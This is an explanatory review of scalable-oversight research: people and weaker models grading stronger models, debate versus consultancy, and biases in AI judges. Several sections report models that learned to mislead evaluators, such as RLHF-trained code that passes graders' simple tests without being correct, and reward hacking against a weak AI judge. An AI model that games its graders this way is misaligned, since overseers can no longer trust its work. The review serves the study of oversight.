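Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version, with answer keys in place of the experts. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions while chatting with a model they knew was unreliable. One group got exam questions on specialised subjects. The other got questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question, too little time to read the story. With the model's help, people scored about 10 points higher than the model alone and up to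 36 points higher than they had without it.

Each group had five people, and Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each, so the results come from only eight people. On the exam questions, the excluded person had scored 84% without help, which was higher than the model's score, while the others had scored 57%. The exclusions made sense because sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model.

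Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, re-analysed the data and suggest that part of the gain came from participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest, rather than from questioning the model until its mistakes showed. On the exam questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. A replication by Bowman's team showed the same pattern. The pattern fits this explanation without proving it, because longer conversations may have been about harder questions. On the story questions, the number of messages made no difference.

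People can score higher than a model by answering the questions they know and accepting the model's answers to the rest. Someone who knows the answers to 40% of four-option questions and guesses the rest will score about 55%. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. Accepting its answers instead of guessing raises the person's score to 40% + (60% × 75%), or 85%. That is 10 points better than the model, even though the person has not found a flaw in any of its answers. But if the model is still right 75% of the time overall and correctly answers every question the person knows, the same strategy scores 75%. The gain therefore shrinks as models correctly answer more of the questions people know.

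### Doing worse than deference

Recchia and colleagues designed their first study so that participants could rarely rely on their own knowledge. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants answered each question, discussed it with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and answered again. They knew the model was usually right. When the researchers had asked it the questions directly, it had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly, so the baseline score for always deferring to those answers was 75%.

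Participants scored 55% before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, but they would have scored higher by accepting all its answers.

To beat deference, a grader has to gain more by catching wrong answers than they lose by rejecting right ones. If the model is right with probability p, and the grader rejects a share r of its right answers and catches a share c of its wrong ones, then on two-option questions

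grader's accuracy = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)c

This is higher than p only if c/r is greater than p/(1 − p). When the model is right 75% of the time, graders must reject its wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they reject its right ones. When it is right 95% of the time, they must reject wrong answers at more than 19 times that rate.

The participants managed about twice that rate. They got the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had been wrong, or 38%. Their overall score implies that they also rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. Some of the 72 successes owed little to careful checking. In 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation and didn't contradict it later. In 40, participants drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from the model's replies. Most of the remaining 12 were accidents, such as participants choosing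 the opposite of what they meant.

Half the participants also read arguments that a model had written for each of the two answers, much like a one-round debate. They scored 73% and the others scored 69%, but the planned tests showed no overall benefit. In a further analysis, the arguments improved accuracy only where the model had been wrong. People who saw them also gave less accurate probabilities overall, because doubting the model usually meant doubting a correct answer.

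Always deferring to the model is a good benchmark for someone who just wants correct answers. It is less suitable for judging whether ratings are useful for training, because a grader who accepts everything rewards right and wrong answers equally. These participants accepted about 82% of the model's right answers and 62% of its wrong ones, so their ratings would still have favoured right answers, though not by much.

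### When research increases confidence in a wrong answer

The participants in that study could consult only the model, and spent about seven minutes on each question. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers about 20 minutes to research each question online, and banned them from using other AI tools. Each person answered 48 questions on the same subjects over several weeks. They gave a probability for each answer three times, first before seeing the response from GPT-4 (a stronger model), then after reading it, and again after their research. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time.

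On average, doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, but more so when it was right. Searching online had a similar effect on people judging false news. The participants judging GPT-4's answers scored 74%, or 73% if they also received GPT-4's list of points to check. Experts thought only about 40% of those points were likely to help.

Recchia and colleagues discuss two biases that could explain this. Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. A wrong answer usually comes with some true statements, and people who confirmed those statements may have become more confident in the wrong conclusion too. In the second part of the study, participants could earn $15 for each correct answer,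 but they still became more confident in wrong ones.

It is less clear that seeing GPT-4's answer made people less accurate. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing it and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main study, but two others scored 50% and 58%. With so few people, the true average could easily be eight points higher or lower.

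Other experiments suggest that what graders see affects their judgments. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of assistance on items where the model was unsure. Raters relied too much on the model when they saw its verdict with either its evidence and reasoning or its confidence, but not when they saw only evidence or search results. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. Seeing these answers helped on the 46 questions the model got right but made no meaningful difference on the 76 it got wrong. People who answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers did not show this pattern.

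Better AI assistance can improve people's performance without making them a useful addition to the AI. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Recchia et al., 2026) cites a study in which critiques written by a model called CriticGPT improved people's performance, but people and the model together did no better than the model alone. The paper also cites a review of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people alone outperformed the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when they didn't.

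### Authors trained to win approval

Nobody had trained the models in these experiments to get their mistakes past the people checking them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training for approval makes a model's errors harder to spot. In one experiment, ten science and engineering students with Python programming experience judged whether programs were correct. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases.

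Because the researchers did not have enough human ratings to train a reward model for programs, they imitated how the students checked them. In a pilot, the students had used an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a small model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem. A program that worked on short lists but crashed on long ones could earn the full reward. The reward's correlation with the students' judgements was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between the students themselves. To check whether the programs really worked, the researchers used an average of 34 tests per problem.

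After the model was trained, students approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, but the programs were barely more likely to be correct. Wen and colleagues also ran two versions of an experiment in which people had three minutes to judge answers to questions about long stories. One version used a reward model trained on judgements of similar answers, and the other used a reward model trained on general preferences.

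| Task | Judgements that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Stories, specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

The students were at least as careful with the trained model's programs as with the untrained model's, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's incorrect programs often passed all the students' tests, while the untrained model's typically failed the first one. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, which made the students rely more on tests.

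Later work has cast doubt on the story results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found that the training software had cut the stories so short that the model lacked the information it needed in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model, complete stories and a few other changes. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had not improved in the original experiment. They did not repeat the specific-reward version or ask people to judge the new answers.

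In reply, Wen and colleagues said that many developers cut long texts, and that they had withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long source. That is a reasonable way to study weak graders, but they had presented the training as standard practice in the original paper. A model that can't see the story can learn little except how to sound convincing, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that have the information to answer correctly.

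The programming result has held up better. The software cut off 30% to 35% of the programming problems and limited the length of the solutions, which may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. No one seems to have repeated the human part of the experiment. The result is good evidence that a model can learn to pass the checks people make without doing the task better. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, where the reward is usually less crude than two easy tests.

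People use similar shortcuts outside experiments. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which users took fluent writing or the presence of citations as signs of accuracy, and experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Such habits influence a model's training only to the extent that they affect the ratings. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes this point about sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users who are wrong, citing work by Shapira and Benade. They showed that training on human preferences can make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on the bias in the ratings.

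### Near-experts and deep experts

Hiring experts as raters should help, but an expert in a broad field may know little about a particular question. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared two levels of expertise among people judging long, referenced reports written by AI systems. Four computer scientists served as near-experts, judging reports on questions they had picked from a list as being in or near their field. The same four and a mathematician served as deep experts, judging reports on questions they had written themselves about topics they knew intimately. The two groups were mostly the same people, so differences in general ability are unlikely to explain the results.

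One of their jobs was to flag irrelevant paragraphs, which an AI judge also did. The researchers later showed the experts 151 cases where they had disagreed with the AI judge, and any reasons it had given. The experts could keep their own judgement, switch to the AI's, or call the difference subjective. They kept their own in about 15% to 17% of cases, both as near-experts and as deep experts. They switched more often as near-experts and called the difference subjective more often as deep experts.

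This difference was statistically significant, but the test treated the 151 disagreements as independent even though they came from only five people. There was also no answer key, so some of the near-experts who switched may have been right. Someone who knows less about a topic has more to learn from a good explanation but is also less able to recognise a bad one.

How well an AI judge appears to perform can depend on which experts it is compared with. When experts rated separate aspects of each report, the AI's overall scores matched those of near-experts on 67% of comparisons and those of deep experts on 59%. That gap could be due to chance, and on relevance alone the AI agreed more with the deep experts.

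### Ruling out wrong answers

Specialists who can't answer a question may still be able to rule out a wrong answer. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient, for example, may be sure that the problem isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI model's accuracy from such judgements. For each multiple-choice question, the researcher picks one option at random and asks the specialist responsible for it whether it is correct. A yes gives the right answer, and a no rules out one wrong answer. The specialist doesn't need to see the model's answer, which avoids the risk of deferring to it.

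Suppose each question has K options, and consider only those where the specialist said no. A correct answer from the model never matches the rejected option. A wrong answer matches it with probability 1/(K − 1), because the rejected option is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. If q is the share of questions on which the model avoided the rejected option, its estimated accuracy is

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

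For example, suppose a model answers 300 four-option questions and chooses the rejected option on 24. Then q is 276/300, or 0.92, and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.92 − 2, or 76%. The specialists have caught 24 errors, and each counts as three because two out of three wrong answers go undetected. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions of the process.

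The drawback is a larger random error. With 300 rejections, the estimate in this example would typically be off by 4.7 points, compared with 2.5 points if the researcher knew the right answer to all 300 questions. Matching that precision takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many questions, or about 3.6 times as many here. With 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time, it takes 71 times as many.

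Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing datasets, but generated the specialists' judgements from the known answers instead of asking people. On medical abstracts, rejections alone gave an estimated accuracy of 68.8%, close to the 70.4% from ordinary labels. On a small set of financial reports from 16 industries, rejections alone gave 10.8%, compared with 19.4% from ordinary labels. Combining rejections with some ordinary labels made the estimates more stable.

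Real specialists would sometimes reject the right option. If 2% of the rejections in the four-option example were wrong, and these mistakes were unrelated to the model's, the estimated accuracy would fall from 76% to about 72%. The method also needs questions with a fixed set of options and a specialist for each option, which makes it hard to use on an essay or a research report.

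## Two AI models arguing before a weaker judge

Someone questioning a single AI model has nobody to point out its mistakes. In debate, a second model points them out and argues for the opposite answer, and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, decides which answer is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models this way, in a contest that one model wins only if the other loses. After training, users could take a model's answer without holding a debate, because the model would have learned to give answers it could defend.

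The proposal rests on the claim that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Suppose a model gives the wrong total for a list of 1,024 numbers, too many for the judge to add up. Its opponent asks for the totals of the first and second halves. If these add up to the wrong total, at least one of them is wrong too, and the opponent asks the model to split that half in the same way. After ten splits, the dispute is about a single number, which the judge can look up.

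Most arguments don't divide so neatly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a dishonest debater could make an argument so tangled that the opponent can't efficiently find the false step. Human judges may also react badly to disagreement. In studies with mock jurors, hearing an opposing expert often made them more sceptical of both good and bad research.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a model's answer is in a similar position to the judge in consultancy. In most experiments, though, researchers make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score only 50%.

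### Debates about a hidden text

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used human debaters, most from a university debate team. The debaters could read a science fiction story, but the judges saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations from the story. Judges answered questions about it correctly 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

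*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported better results with AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help. AI judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Both results fit the claim that lies are harder to defend when an opponent can expose them.

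Hiding a text from the judge helps the honest debater, who can often settle the question by quoting the right sentence. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added tasks such as mathematics and logic, in which AI judges could see everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat consultancy, but it was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, debate made it less accurate. Recchia and colleagues also found no clear overall benefit from showing people arguments for both answers.

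Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen. In consultancy, judges were about as likely to accept its answer when it was wrong as when it was right. In debate, they rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones.

### Changing people's minds about science

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate could correct false beliefs about unfamiliar science and technology. Participants first said whether they believed a general claim, such as that humans have built supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements. In the aircraft example, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded research into them and decided they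 were not viable.

Participants then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Other participants questioned a single copy that argued for one statement. The study covers 507 human decisions, but far fewer people took part in each procedure.

| Procedure | Number of judges or groups | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
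| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Judges who changed their minds after a debate usually switched to the true statement. Of the 92 judges, 19 switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. In consultancy, 16 switched to the true statement and 18 to the false one. Yet consultancy increased judges' average confidence more, from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 for debate.

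The final accuracy after debate, 57.6%, is less impressive. With only 92 judges, the margin of error runs from about 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% that guessing would give. The judges also started at 41.3%, so tossing a coin instead of reading the debate would have been expected to raise their accuracy to 50%.

They started below 50% because Carro and colleagues wrote the false specific statements to fit the false general belief, which about half the judges held. The starting figures therefore don't measure how often the public is wrong about science. Judges who held the false belief went from 20% correct to 44%, and judges who held the true one went from 62% to 70%. No experts in these fields checked the statements.

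### Voting and discussion

Groups did better than individuals. Carro and colleagues formed the 72 groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate separately. After debate, the majority was right in 45 groups, and giving more weight to confident judges raised this only to 47.

Condorcet's theorem explains most of the advantage of voting. In the three experiments that supplied these judges, about 59% of individuals were right after reading a debate. If three such judges make independent errors, their majority will be right about 63% of the time, which is almost exactly what Carro and colleagues found. A larger group's majority could be more accurate, but only if the same debate didn't mislead most of the judges.

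In another experiment, people read a debate and then discussed it in small online groups, which didn't improve their accuracy. They were right 63% of the time before the discussion and 62% after it, although they became more confident. Confidence was still a useful guide to which judgements to trust. After debate, people who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the judges.

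### AI judges that already know the answer

AI judges mostly didn't benefit from the same debates. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79% after debate and from 84% to 77% after consultancy, though only the second drop was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%. Three other commercial models barely changed, while Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%.

All the commercial models were more accurate after debate than people were, although the title of Carro and colleagues' paper could give the impression that people are better judges. The models probably knew many of the facts from their training, so they had less to learn. The researchers also told AI judges to adopt either the true or the false general belief, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Two of the five commercial models then improved significantly after debate. Having three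 or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 vote did not significantly improve accuracy.

### Why debates about Covid-19 went better

Human judges were more accurate in an earlier study by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. The researchers recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on Covid-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies.

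The choice of claims probably explains much of the difference in final accuracy. Rahman and colleagues took their claims from an existing fact-checked set, and the sceptical judges got 62% of them right before the debate, almost as many as the mainstream judges. Someone can distrust the scientific consensus on Covid-19 and still know that a surgical mask filters better than a homemade one. In Carro and colleagues' study, people who held the false general belief usually chose the false specific statement too. Rahman and colleagues' debaters also had sources to cite, and judges could ask them questions.

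The gain was larger in Carro and colleagues' study, 16 points versus 7, but their judges started with more mistakes to correct. The larger gain is therefore not evidence that their debates were better.

We can also use Rahman and colleagues' results to work out how well judges distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Consultants convinced the judge about 84% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 63% when arguing for the wrong one. In debate, the side with the right answer won 70% of the time and the other side won 30%. The judge therefore accepted right answers more often than wrong ones by about 21 percentage points in consultancy and 40 in debate.

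That larger gap would make debate better for training, because debate would reward right answers more reliably. But someone who only wants correct answers would still do better to accept every answer from a model that is right more than 70% of the time.

### When the critic knows more than the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) describe a form of debate in which one copy of a model solves a programming or logic problem and a second copy, the critic, agrees or disagrees with the solution. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. Neither copy has to defend an answer it has judged false. Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

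The judges' score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right solutions and wrong ones. If 70% of solutions are right, a judge who approves everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 41%. The table shows how many points higher judges scored with debate than with a version of consultancy in which the model defended its own solution.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Critic clearly better than judge? | Gain from debate |
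|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | Yes | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | Yes | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | Yes | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | No | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | No | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant, although the first fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In those three pairings, judges approved fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more right ones. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference.

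The part of the condition about the critic's ability is almost simple arithmetic. A judge who adopts all the critic's verdicts gets the critic's score, and so gains only if the critic was the better of the two. In the three successful pairings, the judges finished within three points of the critic. A developer who trusted the critic could get the same result by asking it directly. The judge is useful only if the critic might be dishonest, but Elasky and colleagues let their critics give their actual verdicts.

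The earlier experiments roughly test the condition, although most of them assigned each debater a side. The condition explains why debaters who could read a hidden story helped judges who couldn't, and why Kenton and colleagues found no benefit when the judge and the debaters were the same model. It also fits the gains Carro and colleagues found among human judges, who almost certainly knew less about the topics than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

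Other results show that a more knowledgeable debater isn't enough to make a judge more accurate. Gemma-3-4B, a much weaker model than Claude Opus 4.5, became less accurate after reading Opus's debates. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 both started at about 85% accuracy and read debates written by the same model, but only GPT-5.2 improved. These differences might depend on whether the judge checks the arguments, which Carro and colleagues didn't measure.

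Elasky and colleagues did measure it, but their results can't separate the two parts of the condition. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less after hearing from the critic. For example, gpt-oss-20B checked the solution in 67% to 82% of the reviewed consultancies but only 16% to 31% of the reviewed debates. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

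The weakest judges may do better when the models cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with having two models work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with the cooperative version, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. These results come from only one pair of models.

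### Training a model with a weaker judge

Debate was originally meant for training models on judges' decisions, but none of these experiments did that. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did so in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, replaces the human raters in RLHF with an AI judge. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge stayed the same throughout training, and the model soon became better than the judge at solving the problems.

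In ordinary training, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The model's reward was the share of favourable votes, so six favourable votes gave it 0.75. In debate training, the same model also played a critic, which wrote a short argument against the solution before the judge voted. The critic's reward was the remaining share, or 0.25 in this example. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

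The judge quickly became unreliable without a critic. The model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse, much as Wen and colleagues' programming model won more approval without writing correct programs more often. When a critic was added, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak.

Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% in ordinary training and 74.7% in debate training. Training with the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small. It matters more that accuracy lasted in debate training, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked and wouldn't know when to stop ordinary training.

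Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The judge became less reliable, even with a critic. When the model could also reply to the critic, its accuracy nearly matched what debate training had achieved with the stronger judge. Such replies had made no difference with the stronger judge or in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, so they may be worth adding only when the judge is very weak.

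During debate training, the researchers also limited critiques to 150 words, because in early trials without a limit, the critic soon won almost every debate. Most of the solutions were probably right, so the judge must often have sided with a critic that was wrong. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably make the judge unreliable unless developers restrict the debaters. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the model's answers improved but the critic learned to win with unfounded criticisms.

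Even a well-informed critic may not be able to convince a weak judge. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic using the true answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge was too inconsistent and hard to persuade for the critic to learn from. The problems also had definite final answers, and a weak judge may find it harder to assess arguments about research plans or value judgements.

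## Weaker AI models grading stronger ones

Researchers can't easily change a person's ability without changing anything else about them. The weak and strong students in the grammar study, for example, may also have differed in confidence and effort. With AI graders, researchers can have many models of different ability mark the same answers, with the same instructions and no information about who wrote the answers.

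### University exams

*SciEx* (Dinh, Mullov and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this kind, used models that are now long out of date. Seven models took ten computer science exams from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The lecturers marked the answers, and then three models marked them too. OpenAI's GPT-4V was the best of these three graders, and the table shows how closely its marks for individual questions followed the lecturers'.

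| Author | Average mark from lecturers | Correlation between GPT-4V's and lecturers' marks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 59% | 0.48 |
| GPT-4V | 58% | 0.61 |
| Mixtral | 41% | 0.56 |
| Qwen | 35% | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 | 33% | 0.70 |
| Mistral | 26% | 0.60 |
| Llava | 22% | 0.81 |

GPT-4V's grading was best for the weakest author and worst for the only one that had outscored it. The pattern in between is uneven, and with only seven authors, the overall trend falls just short of statistical significance. Without reference answers, GPT-4V always ranked itself above Claude, whereas the lecturers had scored Claude higher, though only by about one point.

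The lecturers noticed that some models wrote fluent answers with poor content. Among their students, good writing usually went with good content, so fluency was a less reliable sign of good content in AI answers than in student answers.

As with the crowds judging essays, the correlation could also be lower because the answers were more alike, an effect statisticians call restricted range. Suppose GPT-4V's marks differ from the lecturers' by random errors with a standard deviation of 20 points, whichever model wrote the answer. If the lecturers' marks for a weak model have a standard deviation of 28 points, the correlation is 28/√(28² + 20²), or 0.81. If their marks for a strong model have a standard deviation of only 11 points, it is 11/√(11² + 20²), or 0.48. The whole drop from Llava to Claude could therefore come from Claude's marks varying 40% as widely as Llava's.

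Dinh and colleagues don't report how widely each author's marks varied, but such a large difference seems unlikely because Claude's average of 59% left plenty of room for both very good and very bad answers. If the standard deviation had narrowed from 28 points to 22, the correlation would have fallen only to 0.74. So restricted range probably explains only a small part of the drop.

Grading a wide range of answers can also make a grader look better than it is. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), scores from GPT-5-mini, a cheap grader, correlated at 0.84 with those from the stronger GPT-5.2 across all answers, but at only 0.54 among answers to the same prompt. The lower figure matters more to a developer who wants to pick the best of several answers to one prompt.

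### Mistakes that are harder to find

Researchers can avoid the problem of restricted range by counting how many right and wrong answers a grader accepts. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models attempt thousands of problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's solutions without an answer key. To compare how well graders caught different solvers' mistakes, the researchers used only problems that every solver had got wrong at least once in 64 attempts.

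Most graders accepted over 70% of correct solutions, regardless of which model wrote them, but they caught a much smaller share of strong models' mistakes than of weak models' mistakes. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by the weak Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

Suppose the grader accepts 95% of correct solutions from both authors, and that the weak author is right 40% of the time and the strong author 80%. The grader's approval then raises the chance that a solution is correct to 66% for the weak author, but only to 82% for the strong one.

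Solutions by weak models often contained contradictions or arithmetic slips, or never reached a final answer. A grader can notice such errors without being able to solve the problem. Strong models made fewer of them, but were more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake. Training a model against a weaker judge could make this worse.

Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at judging solutions too, but this link was weaker on hard problems. In mathematics, graders' accuracy on hard problems levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. When a strong model had written the solution, replacing a small grader with GPT-4o made little difference.

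Graders often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, much like the student grading a grammar test in the simple model. This led them to reject correct solutions when their own were wrong. On hard problems, GPT-4o had made a mistake in its own working in 39% of the cases where it rejected a correct solution.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) found a similar pattern with newer models and harder mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught mistakes by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, more easily than mistakes by the other two. As a grader, Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly everything as correct.

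### Models that make the same mistakes

A grader that compares an answer with its own will accept a mistake it would have made itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether this helps authors who resemble the grader. Nine models graded other models' written answers to 8,707 questions without a key. The researchers used multiple-choice versions of the questions to measure how similar each grader was to each author:

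similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models would choose the same option if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose each gets 70% of four-option questions right. Both would be right 49% of the time and would choose the same wrong option 3% of the time, for an expected agreement of 52%. If they actually agree 76% of the time, their similarity is 0.24/0.48, or 0.5. (Goel and colleagues used the probability that each model gave to every option, not just its choice.)

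All nine graders gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. After allowing for the graded models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Qwen2.5-7B had scored lower on the multiple-choice questions (41% against 51%). The Qwen models did unusually well on written answers, so part of Qwen2.5-7B's lead may reflect better answers. But most models did somewhat worse on written answers than on multiple choice, so the grader must have accepted many wrong answers from Llama.

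Graders in general accepted too many wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B was lenient with every model it graded. Qwen2.5-72B was good at catching weak models' mistakes but became more lenient as the models it graded got stronger. Goel and colleagues point out that the stronger models were also more similar to Qwen2.5-72B. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest another explanation, that strong models' mistakes are harder for any grader to find.

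*Verification Mirage* (2026) separates these explanations better. Six models graded their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images, without knowing which model had written them. They were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after the researchers allowed for lenient graders and for mistakes that all the models miss.

Using a panel of different models may not solve this. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them.

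### What an answer key does

The grader's ability seems to matter much less when there is an answer key. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, with the official answers and scoring criteria where the examiners had published them. Two fairly cheap models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each ran at three levels of reasoning effort (roughly, how much a model thinks before it responds), which made six graders. Each of the six also answered the questions. Lin added a sheet of official answers and an empty sheet, and each grader marked all eight sheets three times, producing 3,456 grades.

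Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences in how generous the graders were explained only 0.2%. Nearly all the rest came from graders disagreeing about particular answers. More reasoning effort raised the average mark for GPT-5.6 Luna's answers from 79% to 93%, but when graders used more reasoning effort, their marks changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. Six graders based on more expensive models gave almost the same marks as the cheap ones.

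Lin measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance in marks that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = answer variance / (answer variance + grader variance + residual variance)

Unlike an ordinary correlation, the intraclass correlation (ICC) falls when one grader is harsher than another. Suppose one grader gives three answers 60, 70 and 80, and another gives them 70, 80 and 90. The ordinary correlation is 1. The estimated variance is 100 for the answers and 50 for the graders, with no residual, so the ICC is 100/150, or 0.67. Lin's six graders had an ICC of 0.92.

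A restricted range of marks lowers the ICC too. On six questions without published criteria, the ICC was only 0.47. The graders' marks for the same answer differed by about as much as on questions with detailed criteria, but the answers' average marks had a standard deviation of only 4 percentage points, compared with at least 22 on the other questions.

To find out which part of the rubric mattered, Lin had the graders mark 12 of the questions again with less guidance.

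| What the graders had | ICC |
|---|---|
| Detailed criteria and official answer | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

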